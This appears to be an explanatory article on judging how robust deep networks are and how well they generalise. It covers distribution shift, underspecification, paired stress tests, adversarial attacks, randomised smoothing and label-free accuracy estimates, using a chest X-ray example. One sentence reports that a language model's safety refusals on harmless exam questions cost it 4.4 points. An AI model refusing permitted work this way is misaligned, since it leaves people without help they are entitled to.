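# Evaluating the robustness and generalisation of deep networks through their representations, their behaviour and simpler models that imitate them

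## What is being evaluated, and what a test score leaves out

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of the object in it. Developers train the network on examples with known answers, called labels, instead of writing the rules themselves. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network gets most of these examples right. Before training, developers set aside other examples as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of the test set that the network gets right, and it is usually the first figure people quote about a network.

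Generalisation means being right on inputs that were not used in training. Robustness is narrower, and means still giving the right answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as when a photograph is slightly blurred. A network can have high test accuracy and still fail on data that differ from its test set. Evaluators try to find such failures before anyone relies on the network.

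In this invented example, a hospital wants to evaluate a trained network, called the target network, that classifies chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. The network is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled images from that hospital, an accuracy of 90%. Chance in the choice of test images has little effect on this figure. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, so accuracy on further images from the same hospital is probably between 88% and 92%. A second hospital would like to use the network and has 1,000 unlabelled images of its own, but this calculation does not cover them.

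### Layers and representations

A network works in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write the step as

$$a^{(l)} = f(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)})$$

Here $a^{(l-1)}$ is the incoming list, $W^{(l)}$ a table of weights, $b^{(l)}$ a list of offsets, and $f$ a simple function applied to each number, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input.

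We can picture a representation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The pneumonia images then form one cloud of points and the healthy images another. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) studies the second-to-last layer, because the final answer is only a linear readout of that layer, meaning that the network adds up the numbers there with fixed weights. If a flat boundary separates the two clouds, the readout can tell the classes apart.

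### Four ways in which the data can change

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if they come from a source with different statistics or classes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use.

The mildest change is a fresh sample from the same source, such as next month's X-rays from the same machines and similar patients. A randomly chosen test set measures only this case. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training source. The test doesn't show whether that source has stayed the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues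 (2024) used two sets of chest X-rays from a single institution. The collection periods overlapped, but the second ran almost a year later. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their COVID-19 classifier scored 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Inputs can also be damaged. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the benchmark ImageNet-C adds pixelation, blur, artificial snow and other corruptions to them at several strengths. The original labels still apply, so the test images don't need to be labelled again.

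An adversarial input has been deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer, with changes too small for people to notice. The attacker searches for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that the network's answer to x + δ differs from its answer to x. Because the search targets one particular network, the result describes performance on the worst input within that limit, whereas a corruption score describes average performance under damage that was not chosen to cause errors.

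In the remaining case, the test data come from a new source, sometimes with new classes. The second hospital is a new source with the same two classes. ObjectNet, a crowdsourced benchmark, has photographs of objects from ImageNet's classes in different settings and arrangements. Khaitan and Banerjee also use SVHN, a set of images whose classes have no counterpart in their network's training data. A network cannot predict a class it has no output for, so researchers usually keep its representation, train a new final classifier on it, and measure how well the classifier performs.

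### AUROC, calibration and rank correlation

Accuracy depends on how common each class is. If 900 of the first hospital's 1,000 images showed healthy lungs, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would match the target network's 90%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), doesn't depend on how common each class is. It is the chance that a random member of one group has a higher score than a random member of another, with ties counting half. For the X-ray network, the score is the probability of pneumonia it outputs, and the groups are sick and healthy patients. The program that always says no gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Evaluators also use AUROC to measure how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

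A study of pneumonia classifiers shows how AUROC is used and how it can overstate a network's ability. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A classifier trained on images from the first two scored 0.931 on new images from those sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The gap arose partly because pneumonia was much more common at one training site than the other, with 34.2% of Mount Sinai images labelled as pneumonia against 1.2% of NIH images. A rule that ignored the images and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two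 sites, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. When tested on each site separately, where recognising the hospital does not help, the pneumonia classifier scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was in the training images from each site. When it was equally common at both sites, the network scored 0.739 on images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and two of the study's five comparisons between internal and external data found no significant drop. But because the gap widened when the training rates differed, it is hard to attribute to Indiana's images being harder.

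AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the images. If every predicted probability were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor relying on those probabilities would be misled. Calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure, is how closely a network's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 images given an 80% probability of pneumonia should show pneumonia. On a plot of observed against predicted probability, good calibration gives a slope near 1. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

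Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. Spearman's version, for n models without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 at the first hospital and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 at the second. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value near 0 would mean that choosing the best network at home is no better than drawing lots. A high value is still compatible with every network doing badly at the second hospital, because ρ contains no information about the level.

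### Fifty networks with the same score

Zech's classifier raised its score by recognising the hospital, which was the wrong signal. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem, in which networks that use the right signal and networks that use the wrong one get about the same test score. They call a training pipeline (the data, network design and training procedure) underspecified if it can return many different networks with about the same error on held-out data. This error is $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average loss of network f over inputs X and right answers Y from the training source P. If many networks come close to the minimum error and the pipeline checks only $R_P$, its arbitrary choices determine which network it returns.

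Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so the two cannot be distinguished from early case counts. In the team's simulation, pairs of β and D that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

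In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting point of training and the order of the data. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying only the last stage of training. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points. The corruptions are at full strength.

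| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Testing any single copy would reveal the fall in average accuracy but not the spread between copies. The ResNet-50 copies vary more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the test set. A purchaser who had only test scores could not tell which copies would do well on corrupted images, because for every corruption the confidence interval for the correlation with test accuracy included zero. But brightness and ObjectNet produced little extra spread, and for BiT the rank correlation between test accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was a moderate 0.47.

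Networks with similar accuracy can also give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet test set and on 51% of ObjectNet. Part of that rise comes from their lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

The effects were smaller and noisier in the medical tests. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their seed, varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of them had near-identical calibration on the familiar cameras but diverged on the new one. Ten classifiers of skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. This variation looked systematic for one of those skin types (p = 0.03), but chance could explain it for another.

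The two failures need different remedies. If a misleading signal raises the home score, every copy from the same pipeline should share the defect, so the data or the training must change. If the pipeline is underspecified, some copies may already be good enough, and the difficulty is identifying them. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing down the behaviour a network needs and testing for it explicitly, much as "external validation" in medicine tests a model at sites that supplied no training data.

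Newer work finds the same gap as these experiments from 2020. Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs with many different settings, and found nearly identical accuracy on the classes used in training but markedly different results on new classes. They also compared pairs of publicly released ImageNet networks with the same design, and in some pairs the network with lower test accuracy did better on new data.

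Large language models show a related weakness even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 136 simple tasks, each in four closely related versions, and sampled six answers to every version. They then computed the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right. If five of the six are right, single-try accuracy is 83% but this chance is 5/15, or 33%. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers to a task, four for each version, had to be right. The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions, because the exam includes only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong.

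Benchmark scores can also mispredict how well a model will do a job because the job differs from the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of its own benchmark index. The reasons for such gaps given in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

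### Three kinds of evidence

Beyond the test score, the most direct evidence about the X-ray network is its answers on more inputs, chosen to expose a weakness. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests and describe three designs: accuracy by subgroup (for example, portable versus fixed scanners), accuracy on shifted data, and comparisons within matched sets, such as the same X-ray with and without the metal token. When labels are missing, an evaluator can try to estimate accuracy from the answers alone.

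Evaluators can also study the representations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. A probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, might show that the X-ray network encodes which hospital an image came from. But distribution shift can also undermine this internal evidence. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a "refusal" feature in a language model, and the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

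The third approach is to build an imitator, a simpler model that reproduces the target network's outputs and is easier for a person to read than a network like Zech's classifier, which has nearly seven million parameters. The imitator's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the target network, so a faithful imitator also reproduces the network's mistakes.

These methods differ in what they demand of the evaluator:

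| Evidence | Network's internals | Labels | Data from the new source | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on labelled new data | No | Yes, for the new data | Yes | No |
| Answers on altered home data | No, except for many adversarial searches | Home labels | No | No |
| Label-free estimate | Often outputs only | Home labels | Yes, unlabelled | For some methods |
| Probe | Yes | Labels for the property in question | Only to check that the finding holds there | No |
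| Geometry of representations | Yes | Home labels | No | Yes, to learn which values go with failure |
| Imitator | No, if it learns from outputs | No; the target network's answers replace them | Only to check fidelity there | The imitator itself |

The second hospital can use every row except the first, and it could use that one too if it had some of its images labelled. If a radiologist labelled 200 and the network was right on 160, the estimated accuracy would be 80%, give or take about six points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop from 90%, but not a small one. The other rows matter most when labels are slow or expensive to get, or when the developers do not yet know which hospital will be next.

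## Testing the network's answers on changed inputs

The first hospital can learn more than a single accuracy figure from its 1,000 labelled X-rays. If a change to an image does not alter the correct diagnosis, the evaluator can reuse the label and compare the target network's answers on the original and the changed copy.

### Paired images and changed answers

The evaluator and a radiologist first decide which changes to an X-ray should not affect the network's answer. A slightly darker exposure or a missing metal token should not affect a diagnosis of pneumonia, but cropping off the base of a lung could, because the infection might be there. The strength of the change also matters, since nobody can make a diagnosis from an almost black X-ray. The radiologist should therefore check a sample of the changed images to confirm that their labels are still correct.

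The evaluator then makes a changed copy of every image, runs both versions through the network and sorts the results into four groups. In the X-ray example, darkening the images changes 60 of the 1,000 answers:

| | Right after darkening | Wrong after darkening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 90% to 87%, although the answers change for 60 patients (6%), because 15 corrections offset a third of the new errors. The corrections are probably luck, since darkening adds no information about the lungs and may only have moved images that lay close to the network's boundary between sick and healthy across it. The corrected answers therefore depend on the exposure, just as the new errors do. The network is right at both exposures on only 855 images, so its accuracy would be 85.5% if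 every patient got the less favourable of the two exposures.

When there are more than two classes, a network's answer can change from one wrong class to another without affecting its accuracy. This can't happen with two classes, because every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Pairing has a statistical advantage too. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right among n images, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

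$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 45 and c = 15, the standard error is 0.77 percentage points, so the three-point fall is nearly four standard errors. Two separate samples of 1,000 patients with the same accuracies would give a standard error of 1.4 points, and chance would be a much more plausible explanation for the same fall.

The evaluator should repeat the count for each subgroup. Suppose that 100 of the images come from portable scanners, that the network is right on 85 of them before darkening, and that they account for 33 of the 45 new errors and 3 of the 15 corrections. Accuracy on the portable images drops from 85% to 55%. On the other 900, 12 new errors and 12 corrections cancel out, so accuracy stays at 90.6%. The overall figure of 87% does not show that the drop is confined to portable images, which often come from patients too ill to leave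 their beds.

A chest X-ray network with a good reported score failed on a hidden subgroup of patients. The doctoral thesis *Data Matters* (Marcu, 2023) describes how Rueckel and colleagues found this in 2020 while studying the detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by putting a tube into the chest, and most of the positive scans in the data showed patients who already had one. Rueckel's team tested the network on patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube yet, and found that it detected the condition only where a tube was visible. It therefore missed the undiagnosed patients it was supposed to find.

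Testers have to think of a subgroup before they can test it, and estimates for small subgroups are imprecise. The 55% on portable scanners has a standard error of five points, and among dozens of groups that size, a few will look bad by chance.

### Corrupted images and re-collected test sets

Corruption sets such as ImageNet-C apply one list of changes to a whole test set, so researchers can compare networks on the same damage. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers often average the results over all types of damage, which can hide differences between them, just as averaging over patients can hide differences between subgroups. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and Heller tested in 2021 averaged 25% over four types of damage, but the separate scores ranged from 9% to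 61%. A hospital should look at the results for the types of damage its own machines can produce.

A corruption can also add new features to an image. Marcu studied tests that hide part of a photograph behind a patch, or cut it into squares and shuffle them, and found that researchers had made wrong assumptions about these side effects, which made some of the tests invalid. A black patch, for example, removes information but also adds four sharp edges and a dark shape. If the network's answer changes, the evaluator cannot tell whether the hidden part or the added patch caused the change. Comparisons between networks are also less reliable, because some networks are trained on patched images and may do better on the test only for that reason.

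As a control, the evaluator can put the same black patch over a corner of the X-ray, outside the lungs. If this changes as many answers as a patch over the lungs, the patch itself is probably the cause. The evaluator should also process the darkened images with the same software as the originals, since saving a file in a compressed format alters it slightly.

Researchers can avoid artificial changes by re-collecting the test set. They gather new examples by the original procedure and label them, so the differences are ones that really occur. Shenouda's team came close to this with its second, later set of chest X-rays. But the examples in a re-collected set are not paired with the old ones, so the evaluator cannot count changed answers. A lower score may mean only that the new cases are harder, though networks that do well on the old set often do well on the new one.

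### Reworded questions for language models

To test a language model, the evaluator can reword a question, reorder its clauses or answer options, or replace its names and numbers. New numbers usually change the correct answer. When they do, the model's answer should change too, so the evaluator works out the correct answer to each version and counts how often the model gets all of them right.

The exam by Kelly and colleagues uses such variants. The four versions of each task form a family: an original question and three variants, with new names, reordered clauses or a different image layout. If $c_j$ of the six sampled answers to version j are right, the family's score is

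$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

which is the chance that four answers drawn from each version, sixteen in all, are right. The measure is severe: a single error among a family's 24 answers leaves single-try accuracy at 96% but cuts the family's score to 33%.

This explains how the top five models fell from near-perfect scores on single tries to an average of 86%. The table shows five of the 18 models, and its last three columns all use the sixteen-answer measure.

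| Model | Single try | All families | Maths and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Part of that gap comes from safety refusals on harmless questions, which lowered Opus's score by 4.4 points. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is nearly as consistent as the leaders at maths and algorithms but passes fewer than half of the vision families. More reasoning does not help much with vision. When the team switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its maths score fell by 42 points and its vision score by only 3.

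A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail a whole family of versions together. Gemini 4 Carbon has a 93.8% chance of getting four answers to one version right, so if its failures on the four versions were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families. It passes 80.5%, and the excess is below eight points for all of the top 12 models, so most of the failures are slips on single versions rather than signs of a missing skill. However, different models often slip on the same version. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions had 11 wrong answers in total.

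A language model can answer the same question differently on a second try, so repeated sampling matters. Without it, the evaluator might blame the new wording for a change that would have happened anyway. About half of the models' shortfall on the exam came from versions they got wrong all six times, and the other half from versions they got wrong only sometimes. The X-ray test doesn't need repeated sampling because an ordinary image classifier gives the same output every time for the same image.

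The exam is weaker evidence for comparing models with people. Human volunteers without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the top models' single-try accuracy. But the volunteers never saw the variants or repeated a question, so nobody knows how they would score on all sixteen answers.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Variants help to detect this, because a model that has memorised the original should do worse on the new versions. In the exam, originals and variants were about equally hard for the top 12 models, with at most 4.5 points between them, as expected of newly written questions. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of the 544 questions, to keep the rest out of future training data.

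Familiar material can mislead a model even when the test question is new. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that the writers had changed, and either solved a well-known puzzle that the question resembled or accepted a false premise.

A similar problem arises at the hospital if X-rays of the same patient are in both the training set and the test set. The network may recognise the patient, and darkening the test images does not remove this overlap.

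### Searching for the worst change

Darkening is only one possible change to an image, and another might do more harm. An adversarial attack searches for a more harmful one within a limit. Under the most common limit, written ℓ∞, no colour value in the image may change by more than ε. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The ℓ2 limit instead restricts the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

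The simplest attack takes one step. It computes how the network's loss J, a measure of its error, would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,\theta,y))$$

Here x is the image, y its label and θ the network's weights. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the direction each time and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

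How robust a network appears can depend on the strength of the attack. *Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) reports attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03. The one-step attack caused errors on 36% of the images, and PGD on 96%. Tested with only the one-step attack, the network would have seemed fairly robust. Another attack may succeed where one fails, so accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

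RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks, and counts an image as a success only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows how a single attack can make a network look robust when it isn't. The paper tested a face classifier with a privacy defence called MID and a test accuracy of 95.0%. Under Square, an attack that tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, the classifier's accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 0.2% for an otherwise similar classifier without the defence. The other three attacks reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0.9%, 0.9% and 16.9%, and all four together reduced it to 0%.

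The combined figure is lower than any single one because different attacks succeed on different images. The mean over the four attacks, 27%, would be badly misleading. *TASER* (2026) warns against relying on such an average because a real attacker can choose the best attack for each image.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. Some defences pass the image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise, before classifying it. The generator's random steps make it harder to find the direction in which an attack should change the image. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such defences, and one in which PGD did better once it averaged the direction over many random runs. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific defence.

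The ranking of networks depends on the limit set on the size of the change to each image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image. A network's accuracy at limit ε is the share of images for which that change is larger than ε, so one set of attacks gives the accuracy at every limit. The team tested 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. When they varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places when the ℓ∞ limit varied.

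Results under different types of limit are even harder to compare. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an ℓ∞ attack changes each value by 0.03, the total change has an ℓ2 length of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66. That is more than six times the ℓ2 limit of 0.25 that Garaev and colleagues describe as widely used. People can't see either change, but the ℓ∞ attack is much stronger.

### How robust image classifiers are now

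The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the altered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench, the newest of them from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.3% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary network gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, so robustness comes with some loss of accuracy on those images. On ImageNet, the robust networks are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design.

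Newer papers report similar accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 93.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 67.9% under AutoAttack, with a smaller network than the record holder. Its new training method raised the AutoAttack figure by about half a percentage point. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four of the strongest ImageNet networks, whose accuracy ranged from 71.0% to 79.7% on unaltered images and from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack. On images designed to make these networks disagree, their answers matched people's only about as often as expected by chance.

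So even the best image classifiers fail on many images after changes that people would hardly notice. This matters more to the second hospital if someone might tamper with its X-rays, perhaps to support a false insurance claim. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that small adversarial changes rarely arise by accident. A network with no adversarial robustness may still classify darker images accurately, and the corruption and subgroup tests are more informative for an ordinary purchase.

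### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

Attacks can show that a harmful change to an input exists, but they cannot rule one out. A certificate rules out harmful changes within a given radius of an input by proving that the network's answer stays the same there. Checking this exactly is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast in every case.

Randomised smoothing gets around this by building a new classifier out of the old one. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the network gives this top answer to a noisy copy, and $p_b$ the probability of the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the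 guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The smoothed answer cannot change as long as the ℓ2 length of the change to the image is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9.

The formula follows from how much two clouds of noise overlap. Changing the image by a length r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The new cloud still covers most of the old one, which limits how much the votes can shift. At worst, the top answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_b) + r/σ). The winner can't change until these two probabilities are equal, and setting them equal and solving for r gives R.

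Suppose the hospital smooths its X-ray network with σ = 0.5, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies of one image "pneumonia" and 10% "no pneumonia". The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. In practice the evaluator estimates these probabilities from a sample of copies and has to use a cautious lower bound for $p_a$, so that the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Even when every copy agrees, this lower bound stays below 1, which limits the radius. With 1,000 copies the bound is 0.001^(1/1,000), or 0.993, and the radius cannot exceed 1.23. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 1.91, but the network has to process a hundred times as many copies.

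More noise allows larger radii but also hides details that the network uses. Most networks classify noisy images poorly unless trained on them. A later approach first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, so that an existing network can classify it. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested this cleaning step on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the cleaned copies drifted further from the originals as the noise increased. They then trained the classifier on the worst cases of drift, which improved its certified accuracy. In ImageNet tests for *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

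Brau and colleagues prefer networks whose layers are built so that the scores can change at most L times as much as the input. Certifying an answer then takes one run and no added noise. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 × L), or 0.71 when L and the gap are both 1. This doesn't help with the hospital's existing network, because an L calculated by multiplying its layers' limits together is usually so large that the radius is close to zero.

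A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If the smoothed network misses a case of pneumonia and its answer has a certified radius of 0.64, it also misses the pneumonia on every image within that distance. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. This is a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under the worst change within that radius, while its accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. The smoothed network is a different classifier from the original, so the hospital would have to use the smoothed version to benefit from the guarantee.

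The certified radius of 0.64 is small compared with everyday changes. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Mildly darkening the image, by 0.05 at every pixel, is a change of length 11.2, more than 17 times the radius.

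## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

The tests in the previous section reuse the first hospital's labels. The second hospital has no labels for its 1,000 images, but it can still run the target network on them. A label-free method estimates the network's accuracy from its answers and confidences.

The obvious method is to average the network's confidence on the new images, which works if the network is well calibrated on them. However, networks calibrated on the training distribution are seldom calibrated on other distributions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested this method on natural shifts from ImageNet in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, and average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 18 percentage points. Recalibrating the network on data from the training distribution reduced the error to 6 points.

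### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose a network labels every image of hazy lungs as pneumonia and every image of clear lungs as healthy. At the first hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. All 500 have hazy lungs, but so do 100 of the healthy patients, so the network is right on 900 images. At the second hospital, 840 images show hazy lungs and 160 show clear lungs.

Perhaps more of the patients there are ill. If 800 have pneumonia, and a fifth of the 200 healthy patients have hazy lungs as before, there will be 840 hazy images, and the network will be right on 960 of the 1,000. Or perhaps hazy images are more common there, but five in six of them still show pneumonia. Then the network will be right on 700 of the hazy images and all 160 clear ones, or 860 in total. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so they can't be used on their own to determine whether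 the network's accuracy is 96% or 86%.

Statisticians call the first case label shift, where the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. The second is covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but a given image is as likely to show pneumonia as before. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, unless something is known about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the home data, the unlabelled new data and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each label is for each new image. Therefore, no method works for every kind of shift.

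### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). The evaluator gives each image a score s, such as the network's highest class probability, and chooses a threshold t so that the share of home images below it equals the error rate at home. The estimated error on the new data is the share of new images below the same threshold:

$$\Pr_{\text{home}}[s(x)<t] = \text{error}_{\text{home}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = \Pr_{\text{new}}[s(x)<t]$$

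The target network is wrong on 100 of the first hospital's 1,000 images, so the threshold goes just above its 100 lowest confidence scores. At the second hospital, the network's confidence is below that threshold on 220 of the 1,000 images (22%), so its estimated accuracy there is 78%.

The threshold is set so that 100 home images fall below it, the same number that the network gets wrong. The two sets of images differ, because some answers below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong, but on the home data these two kinds of exception are equal in number. The estimate for the new data is correct only if they are equal in number on that data too. If wrong answers above the threshold outnumber right answers below it, the estimate is too high.

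The table gives the average error of three estimators in percentage points, after recalibration on home data. The ATC column uses the entropy of the network's probabilities as the score instead of the highest probability. The disagreement method, described next, compares two training runs.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.89 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
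| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, and the "new subtypes" are subclasses of these that were missing from the training data. ATC is still the best of the three methods on new subtypes, but errors of 11 and 18 points are too large for most decisions. The second hospital has the same problem if it treats kinds of patients that the first one rarely sees.

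Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that uses one reliable and one misleading feature. ATC estimates its accuracy exactly when only the misleading feature's link to the label changes. It overestimates accuracy when the strongest values of the reliable feature are missing from the new data, as they might be if the second hospital X-rays its patients at an earlier stage of pneumonia.

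### Disagreement between two training runs

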